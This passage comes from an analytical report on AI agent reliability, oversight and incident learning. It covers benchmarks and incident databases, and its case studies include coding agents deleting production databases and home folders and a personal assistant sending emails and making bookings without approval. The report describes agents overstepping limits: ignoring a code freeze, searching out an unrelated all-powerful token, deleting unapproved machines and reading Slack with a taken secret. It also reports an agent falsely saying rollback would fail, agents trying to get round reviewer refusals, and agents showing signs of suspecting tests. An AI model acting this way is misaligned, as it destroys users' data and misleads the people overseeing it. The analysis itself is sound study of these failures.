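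Each model made five attempts at 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and at 26 simulated conversations with airline customers. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate in the airline conversations and barely visible on the web tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence matched their success rate better. They improved little at repeating a success or predicting which tasks they would fail. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline conversations.

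The consistency formula makes this record look somewhat worse than it would seem to a user. An agent scores 0.64 whether it succeeds in 10 per cent or 90 per cent of its attempts at every task. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on capability, which is useful for diagnosis. But someone waiting for a refund cares about getting the right decision, and an agent could make many more right decisions without its consistency score changing.

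### Succeeding every time

An average success rate, by contrast, tends to make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and its failures are independent, it completes eight different tasks in a row only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To complete all eight in 90 per cent of attempts, it would need to succeed on 98.7 per cent of tasks.

Agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing bookings, issuing refunds and updating insurance claims. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, so an agent failed if it changed the right booking but also altered another. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of its attempts. It passed almost half of the tasks all 20 times, because its failures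 were concentrated in the rest. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have had a 0.03 per cent chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 4 | 308 | 195 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
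| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |

The first five rows are OpenAI models in order of release. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, succeeded less often on average than GPT-5.4, but it passed every attempt on almost twice as many tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 on both measures, so progress wasn't steady. GPT-6 Astra's large gain in repeatability came after GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model that Rabanser and colleagues tested. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, shows a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra.

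Companies find it harder to learn from intermittent failures than from consistent ones, which a single test reveals and engineers can reproduce at will. If an agent fails a task one time in 20, a tester who runs the task once will probably see the agent succeed, and an engineer investigating a user's complaint would have to run it 59 times to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the failure. Intermittent failures are common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 tasks, in which agents passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

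Some tests show much smaller gaps. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which has 467 long tasks with chains of dependent steps, the strongest models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed five times in a row rather than once, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. However, models that are nearly perfect on tidy tasks may do less well on untidy ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary tasks with versions that contain realistic hazards, and the five best models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the ordinary versions and first on the hazardous ones. Most of the loss came from tasks that models could no longer do on any attempt, so retrying wouldn't have helped.

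Li and colleagues also checked whether nearly 80,000 failed attempts showed visible signs of failure, which matters a great deal for early release. In 81 per cent, the agent had changed some records and then ended the conversation normally, as if the job were done. In 67 per cent, the last tool it used hadn't reported an error either. A real customer would have had little reason to complain until, say, the wrong refund arrived. In 43 per cent of the failures, the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which might affect someone other than the customer.

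### Who is watching

In real use, the person who gave the agent the task is the first to observe its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how closely users watch Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

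This interpretation is reasonable, and it means that users who trust an agent don't simply stop watching it. The approvals that experienced users give up may have been a weak check anyway. Users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, according to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*. This rate could mean that nearly all the requests were fine, or that people had stopped reading them. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and a company could learn from that feedback.

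Two things make these figures less reassuring. People who lost work to the agent may have stopped using it well before their 750th session, in which case the figures describe the users for whom it went well. Users can also interrupt the agent only over problems they can see while it is working, and outside programming they can often see less.

People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions that Claude took in other companies' products. People were involved to some degree in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

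Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but an agent may take a hundred actions in one session. If each had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, 55 per cent of such sessions would include at least one. Most irreversible actions are presumably what the user wanted, such as sending an email to a customer, so the figure measures opportunities for permanent harm, not how often harm occurs. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions could be higher for agents that mostly send messages or make payments.

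Companies now use software to do part of the monitoring. In Cursor's code editor, a classifier checks actions that need judgement and blocks around 4 per cent of them. The agent receives the reason for the block and can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations in the mode that uses this classifier. Anthropic has a similar classifier for Claude Code, meant to prevent incidents like one in the company's log, in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program) and it began deleting branches on the shared server as well.

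Replacing user approval with a classifier could help a company learn from early use. The classifier checks actions that a tired user would have approved unread, and if the company logs every block, it gets a count of near-misses and of the actions checked. But a classifier can still miss ordinary mistakes, and when fewer people review the agent's steps, they are more likely to discover those mistakes through the damage they cause.

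### Counting public incidents

Incident databases record some of the failures that become public. Volunteers and researchers build the AI Incident Database mainly from news stories and submissions, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor. Both depend mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

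*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five steps between a harm and its entry in an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who will report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. If half of the cases reaching each step got through it, about 3 in 100 would enter the database. If the share getting through one step fell from a half to a quarter, the count would drop by half even though the agents had not changed.

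The cases that are recorded aren't typical. Incident databases are likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker, but they usually miss slow or scattered harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of growing dependence on a chatbot, which seldom produces a single event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. The databases are therefore useful for finding failures that a company should test for, but they don't reliably show which failures are common.

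Incident reports are an even worse guide to whether agents are improving. If reported incidents double in a year, agents may have become worse, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. Separating these explanations requires a measure of use, such as the number of tasks attempted, and a stable rate of reporting.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to estimate how often incidents occur relative to use. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of matters such as banned accounts and removed content. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents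 per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. The decline remained clear when any one data source was removed.

This is a serious attempt at the right kind of measure, and it makes a large rise in the failure rate per use less likely, but it falls well short of showing an 80 per cent improvement. If people reported one failure in 10 in 2023 and one in 50 in 2025, the ratio of reported failures to usage would have fallen by 80 per cent without any improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine. Much of the usage was also chatbot conversation, and the amount of text processed has grown because newer models write long chains of reasoning. When they compared OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of ChatGPT messages, the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Even that comparison is ambiguous, since a company that gets better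 at finding violations will report more of them.

Trout and colleagues call their result directional and warn that it doesn't cover how severe losses are. They also argue that the worst incidents have become more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Total harm may therefore have grown even if the failure rate fell.

Better figures would have to come from the companies that run the agents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts on X that reported agents misbehaving, concludes that nobody can estimate how often agents misbehave without developers' monitoring data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with the organisations that deploy AI, because their logs can include near-misses as well as harm. Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting such incidents for decades.

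### Where the improvement came from

If agents have become more reliable, the improvement could come from better base models, training on more simulated tasks, tighter permissions or what developers learned from users. All four happened over the same period.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the number of times staff had to intervene fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. These figures don't isolate the effect of learning from early users, because Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the product was changing daily, and the staff had four more months of practice in giving instructions.

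Li and colleagues gave every model in their benchmark the same tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with only 44 for GPT-5.2, and this difference must come from the models rather than from tighter permissions. In everyday use, by contrast, a new classifier or added confirmations could reduce complaints without any change in the model.

Training on simulated tasks is a strong alternative to user feedback. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, in their simulator, rewarding it only when the final records were correct. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's. The training involved no customers, so nobody lost a booking when the model failed. They tested the model in the same simulator, so the gain might be smaller in a real business, but user feedback clearly isn't necessary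 for a substantial improvement.

Cursor's A/B test of Composer is the closest thing to direct evidence that user feedback improves an agent. The test measured whether edits were kept, so its small gain can't be compared with the gain in the simulator.

Feedback from individual users is less suited to improving consistency, because a customer who asks for a refund once doesn't know that the agent would have decided differently on another attempt. This might help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found so little progress on consistency up to mid-2026, though consistency may just be harder to train. They suspect that companies deliberately trained for better calibration and safety, where progress was clearer, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

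A company could settle much of this by training two copies of one model, one on failures that users had reported and the other on an equal number produced by hired testers or a simulator. It would then run both copies many times on new tasks, with the same permissions, and check the final records instead of asking whether anyone was satisfied. Meta similarly trained one copy of a chatbot on newer conversations and another on older ones, but it measured how much people used the chatbot. For an agent, most of the test could run in a simulator, so the company could make the tens of thousands of attempts needed to detect a modest difference without harming more users.

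## Incidents with coding agents that deleted data

Deleted data is a favourable case for learning from early users because businesses notice the loss quickly, complain in public and can often supply a log of the commands. By contrast, a customer may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong record. Between July 2025 and September 2026, users of coding agents from several companies reported deletions. The cases are similar enough to check whether one company's fix kept working and whether other companies adopted it. Some of the fixes were good, but each covered only one product or one way of accessing the data, and later deletions happened in other ways.

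### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a service on which people build and run apps by describing what they want. The project was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune reported that the agent still deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, but a user who believed the agent might not have tried.

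Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode that lets users discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. The separation is the strongest of these fixes because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement and engineers can test it directly.

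### DataTalks.Club and the missing file

Replit's change protected only projects hosted on Replit. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes what went wrong on 26 February 2026 while using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, which builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file".

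Claude advised keeping the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, an existing course platform, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed laptops and left the state file, Terraform's record of the existing servers, on the old one, so Terraform started building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old laptop and didn't notice when Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. Claude then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the whole platform, including 2.5 years of students' work and the automatic backups.

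AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The lasting cost was a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill.

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault," and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He turned on deletion protection and now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it. This is the last step of the learning loop, because the job would reveal within a day if the backups had stopped working.

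He said in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform and knew this project so well that changing it felt natural. That familiarity may have made him less inclined to question a plausible command.

### PocketOS and the stray token

Two months later, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion in a widely read post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

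The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token that would give it permission and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to staging. It sent one command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and nine seconds later the live database and its backups had been deleted.

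The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

Crane wrote the post before anyone knew that the recent data had survived in Railway's separate offsite disaster backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported that the customer was running again with all its data. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still describes the case as one of "significant data loss", and *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* likewise lists Grigorev's data as lost.

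Railway already gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Crane quotes the chief executive's first reaction as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too, and both changes work whichever model sends the command.

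Railway's fix for the token problem was less complete. Crane complained that every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Railway promised to revisit this.

It is unclear whether Cursor or Anthropic changed anything because of the PocketOS incident. Cursor now has a classifier for risky actions, which is the right kind of safeguard, but it may have added it for other reasons.

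### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

OpenAI noted in the first system card for its coding agent, Codex, that with network access the agent might accidentally destroy data in a remote database. At first, Codex ran in an isolated container with no internet access while it worked. OpenAI later let users switch on internet access because, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), early users "told us they understand these risks" and wanted to choose for themselves. Learning from early users can lead a company to loosen a safeguard as well as add one. The change made Codex more useful, since many programming tasks require downloads, but people who haven't yet lost any data may underestimate the risk.

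In June 2026, about two weeks before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned in a system card that the model tended to read instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" (quoted by nocode.tech). In one internal case, a user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, possibly along with unsaved work. OpenAI also found the model slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, and advised people to supervise long coding jobs.

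Soon after OpenAI released its new flagship model, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost every file on his Mac. Two developers also reported losses: Bruno Lemos lost a production database, and Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, cautioned that a few such posts don't prove the model was solely to blame.

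OpenAI had diagnosed the problem by 16 July. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox (a barrier that confines the agent to certain folders) or automatic review of its commands. On a Mac or Linux computer, the variable $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the user's personal folder.

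Confusing two folders explains Shumer's loss well, but not Lemos's. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Lemos's agent had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests" on the database. A folder mix-up wouldn't normally cause that, but the overreach described in the system card would.

OpenAI first changed the instructions Codex receives, steered more users to safer permission modes and added safeguards in the surrounding software, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that the company later strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands and trained its models against destructive behaviour. So OpenAI noticed, diagnosed and repaired at least one fault quickly. Sottiaux said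 such deletions happened "extremely rarely", which is too vague to compare with the rate after the repair.

People continued to report other losses. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one person wrote that a friend's Documents folder had emptied on 22 September, the day the friend first used Codex on a Mac. The friend had the sandbox on, and the log showed no command that deleted the folder, so Codex may not have been responsible. Lasertiger, a user of the later GPT-6 Sol, put the cost of the failure described in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* at more than $10,000. Neither report shows that the home-folder fault returned.

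### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI was training Codex to avoid destroying data well before the July deletions. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a review of user complaints, the company found that when an edit failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. OpenAI also noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's changes. So when it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it simulated a user making conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

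OpenAI built a test to check whether this worked. Scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. If the score is the share of cases in which the model avoided damage, GPT-5.2-Codex still failed in about a quarter of them. The last gain could be noise, because it is small and OpenAI gives no sample size. The test also focuses on whether a model preserves a user's edits, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model won't confuse two folders.

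OpenAI used different tests for its next generation, so the two sets of scores cannot be combined into one trend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions in workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
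| Tried to get round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Seriously misaligned actions in 54,218 replayed Codex tasks | 73 | 34 |

Under the confirmation policy, which sets out when the model should stop and ask, GPT-5.6 Sol took no destructive actions in the workplace test, although it had deleted people's files in July. OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model, and the test used applications such as email and sales software, whereas the July deletions happened during programming work. Regardless, the absence of destructive actions on one set of tasks didn't mean that users' files were safe.

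The replayed tasks are better evidence because they come from real programming work by OpenAI's staff. The worst category of incident that occurred, which includes deleting cloud data without approval, fell from about 1 in 740 tasks with the predecessor to 1 in 1,600 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models attempted the same tasks, so McNemar's test applies. It gives a χ² of at least 14.2, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more often than its predecessor did, but the drop in incidents remained when OpenAI excluded those cases.

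OpenAI attributes this improvement to changes throughout training, starting with the data the model first learned from, and it is unclear how much the July reports contributed. However, GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which is discouraging after PocketOS. In one replayed task, an engineer asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

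### The same folder at two companies

Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a user's home folder in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did much the same thing. Claude Code ran a command to delete three project folders and mistakenly added the symbol for the home folder at the end. The command erased most of the user's Mac, according to a log that Willison (2025) quotes. Users of OpenAI's Codex had also reported large deletions before July 2026. One reported that Codex, running GPT-5.4, had begun to erase their C: drive.

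In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI explained its fault, Claude erased the 700 GB home folder of the developer Sebastien Guillemot. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had been testing safeguards against deletion. To prove that a protective script worked, Claude tried to delete the home folder, and the script failed to stop it. Guillemot (2026) wrote in *Bad news* that many of the files also existed elsewhere.

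These three cases had different immediate causes, so fixing the cause of one wouldn't have prevented the others. A general rule that no agent may delete a home folder would probably have prevented all three, if the operating system or a sandbox had enforced it. The December case was public and gave every developer a reason to adopt such a rule. The later deletions show that the protection either wasn't universal or could be switched off.

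Some lessons spread, mainly through victims' posts. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway customer described adding separate backups after reading Crane's account. Prisma, which makes database software, removed the reset command from its new version. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, cites several earlier deletions and calls them "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Removing the command protects Prisma's users whichever agent they choose, but an agent with full access to a database can still delete its tables directly.

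### Which repair would have stopped the next incident?

Each company could fix only its own product. Replit's separated databases didn't protect Grigorev's AWS account, and Railway's 48-hour delay couldn't save files on Shumer's Mac. But the same methods could have worked in other products, and some would have prevented far more data loss than others.

| Incident | Instruction in force | Would a confirmation prompt have helped? | Limit that would have prevented it |
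|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Code freeze | Probably | No access to the live database |
| DataTalks.Club | Delete only the duplicates | Doubtful | Read-only credentials |
| PocketOS | No destructive Git commands unless asked | Probably, if it named the live database | A token that could only manage web addresses |
| GPT-5.6, home folder | Varied between users | Doubtful | A sandbox around the project folder |

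Instructions are the quickest fix but the least dependable. The PocketOS rule mentioned Git, a program for tracking versions of code, so on a very literal reading, deleting a volume could be said not to break it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent agreed that it had violated its rules. This "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to the question. Replit's agent was confidently wrong about something much easier to check.

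A planning-only mode can have the same weakness if it relies on the model to follow instructions. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor's Plan Mode enforced limits. An agent had deleted files after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

Training can lower the failure rate across all of a model's tasks, including ones that nobody wrote a rule for. OpenAI's replayed tasks suggest that it did, but GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5, so a new model may lose part of the gain.

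Grigorev effectively had a confirmation prompt, since he saw Claude's plan to run the destroy command and let it go ahead. A list of what the command would delete, including the live database, would have given him a better chance of catching the mistake. In the GPT-5.6 cases, a user asked to approve deleting $HOME might have assumed that the variable still pointed to the temporary folder. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. Experienced Claude Code users tend to watch the agent and interrupt it, but that isn't much protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds. In another case, Claude Code allegedly removed 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

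Limits on access would have prevented all four incidents in the table, even if the models had made the same mistakes. One of Grigorev's readers proposed giving the agent read-only credentials and letting it prepare Terraform plans but not carry them out. This is less convenient because a person then has to do every deletion, including the many harmless ones. Delayed deletion and separate backups are a useful compromise, because the agent can finish its work and the user has time to notice a mistake. At PocketOS, a delay would have limited the harm to a brief outage instead of a weekend of lost bookings.

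### Who gave the agent access?

AI companies can reply that these users had given their agents too much power. Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the PocketOS loss partly on a decision to give an agent access to production code. Vaughan writes that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode, without Codex's sandbox or approval settings. Codex uses a sandbox by default when it runs on a user's computer, so most of these users had presumably turned a safeguard off. Grigorev accepts the blame for his loss, and he had ignored good advice from the agent.

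The argument is weaker for PocketOS and Replit. Crane's company, PocketOS, never intended to give the agent access to the live database. The agent found a token that was more powerful than its owner knew, and Railway admits that its own process encouraged this. The Daily WTF criticised Railway for issuing all-powerful tokens and Crane for storing one with the code. Replit itself had allowed an agent in development to reach the live database, which Masad called "unacceptable".

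Even in the GPT-5.6 cases, some users may not have known that the sandbox was off. According to a summary by Renascence, OpenAI later closed a path by which Codex could enter full-access mode unintentionally. Codex also offered to run commands outside the sandbox when they failed inside it. Users who see that offer several times a day have a reason to switch to full access permanently, and a company that studies its early users can count how many do.

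This defence also does not apply to the car rental firms, which had no say in how PocketOS stored its tokens, or to the people who arrived on Saturday to collect a car.

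## Incidents with assistants that spend money and send messages

When a personal assistant sends an unwanted email or books an unwanted table, the only public evidence may be the user's account of what they asked for. This makes the failure harder to diagnose than the deletion of a live database, which a business notices quickly and can usually trace to a specific command. Relying on the user's account also makes it harder to settle who should pay, because a bank or restaurant has to decide whether the user authorised the booking.

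Several such complaints concern Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, a start-up founded by Noah Shinn. Instinct was still invitation-only when the complaints began in August 2026. Users text it as they would a person, and can connect it to their email, calendar, credit card and password manager. It also calls businesses from its own phone, as Constantin reported in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (2026).

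### Five complaints about Instinct

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* gives the date as 21 August. Stanton called the email "innocuous", so the damage was to her trust in the assistant rather than to her relationship with the recipient, but she still disconnected her email. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," she wrote in a post reproduced in Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*.

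The second complaint came from Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company. Three hours after she disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it summarised her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page reports that the connection was off, but that Instinct had kept copies of emails for later searches, the last of which was older than the disconnection. Some less careful reports took the summary to mean that the assistant could still get into her inbox, which would have been a fault for engineers to repair. The retained copies suggest that the disconnection worked and that Vo hadn't been led to expect an archive. The assistant told her that it stored the copies in plain text, but a model's description of its own storage is weak evidence, like the Cursor agent's "confession" after it deleted PocketOS's database.

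Three more complaints had appeared by the middle of September, and Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) traces each to its source. One user asked for the cancellation terms of a flight, and Instinct cancelled it. A man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 for a restaurant booking he hadn't authorised. The booking service Resy suspended a third user's account after Instinct tried too many times to get a table.

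| Complaint | Whose account it rests on | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent without approval | Stanton's | No |
| Emails summarised after disconnection | Vo's | Partly, by having the copies deleted |
| Flight cancelled | One user's post on X | Only if the airline agrees |
| $200 restaurant fee | One user's post on X | Only with a refund |
| Resy account suspended | A Business Insider report | Yes, the suspension was temporary |

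Direct Message News calls the $200 charge a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in the article, so it is unclear which it was. A cancellation fee would mean that the man found the booking in time to cancel it. If it was a no-show fee, he may have learned of the booking only from the charge, and a clearer notification could have helped only in that case.

The flight is the most instructive of the five, assuming the user described it accurately. Instinct reportedly cancelled the booking while trying to display the terms, before it had shown what cancelling would cost. An agent that has to start a cancellation to find out the price can easily complete it by mistake. A company could prevent this by giving the agent a mode for questions in which it can read pages but not submit forms. A mistaken cancellation is also harder to reverse than an unwanted purchase. US rules require airlines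 to offer either a free 24-hour hold or a free cancellation within 24 hours on tickets booked at least a week before departure, which protects a traveller whose agent buys the wrong ticket. The rules give no matching right to restore a ticket that the agent cancelled.

Five complaints can't establish Direct Message News's conclusion that these failures "are not edge cases". Five failures would be alarming if Instinct had completed 5,000 tasks, but very few if it had completed five million, unless most failures went unreported. Several early users were founders and investors with large audiences, whose complaints spread quickly. A less prominent user with the same problem might have told only the company, or nobody.

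The AI Incident Database lists Stanton's and Vo's reports as two incidents. The OECD's monitor combined them into one entry, OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, and classed it as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had documented an actual harm, only a plausible future one. The entry's AI-generated text also goes beyond the evidence by describing Instinct as having continued to access inboxes.

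### What the company changed

According to the AI Incident Database, Spear Street responded that it took these worries about security seriously and had stopped the assistant from doing certain things, but it is unclear which. The unauthorised restaurant booking resembles Stanton's email because in both cases Instinct acted for someone who hadn't approved the action. If the changes came before the booking and covered bookings, they failed, but if they covered only email, they may have worked perfectly without preventing the $200 fee. If a company named the actions it had blocked, its users could check whether the blocks worked.

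Another repair is easier to assess. Peter Yang, a product designer, reported that Instinct wouldn't delete its records of his Gmail when he asked. The team later added a setting for deleting data from outside services, which a user can test by deleting the data and then asking the assistant about last week's email. But users still have to know that they need the setting. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company revised on 26 August, lets a user revoke access to Google and request deletion of what Instinct has collected. These appear to be separate steps, so a person who only revokes access, as Vo did, could leave copies behind.

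The policy also lets Spear Street train models on people's use of Instinct unless they opt out. The opt-out applies only to future training, so the company can keep using models it has already trained on a user's information. It can also still train on anything flagged for safety review, and use the information for improvements other than training. Early users circulated screenshots of the original terms of service, which gave the company a much broader, "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use their material, including for training.

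Spear Street gives stronger protection to data that comes directly from Google's office services, promising not to use it to train, improve or even evaluate AI models. This is a sensible limit on the use of private messages, but it makes some failures harder to learn from. If Instinct misreads an email in Gmail and sends a foolish reply, the company's promise rules out testing its models on the original email. Engineers could test the model on an imitation of the exchange, but they would have to guess which feature of the real email caused the mistake.

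Websites email sign-up codes to check that a person with access to the account is present, but an assistant that can read the inbox can pass this check alone. The privacy terms can't fix this weakness. One early user, Anita Kirkovska, noticed that Instinct had taken a sign-up code from her email to complete a Resy booking. PocketOS's founder wanted destructive commands to require a code sent by text message, which would work only if the agent couldn't read the user's texts.

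Another early user, Alex Cohen, deleted his account after seeing how easily someone could manipulate Instinct through the contents of an inbox. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A prospective user of Instinct would want figures on how often these attacks succeed, like those Anthropic published for its browser agent.

### Why people kept using it

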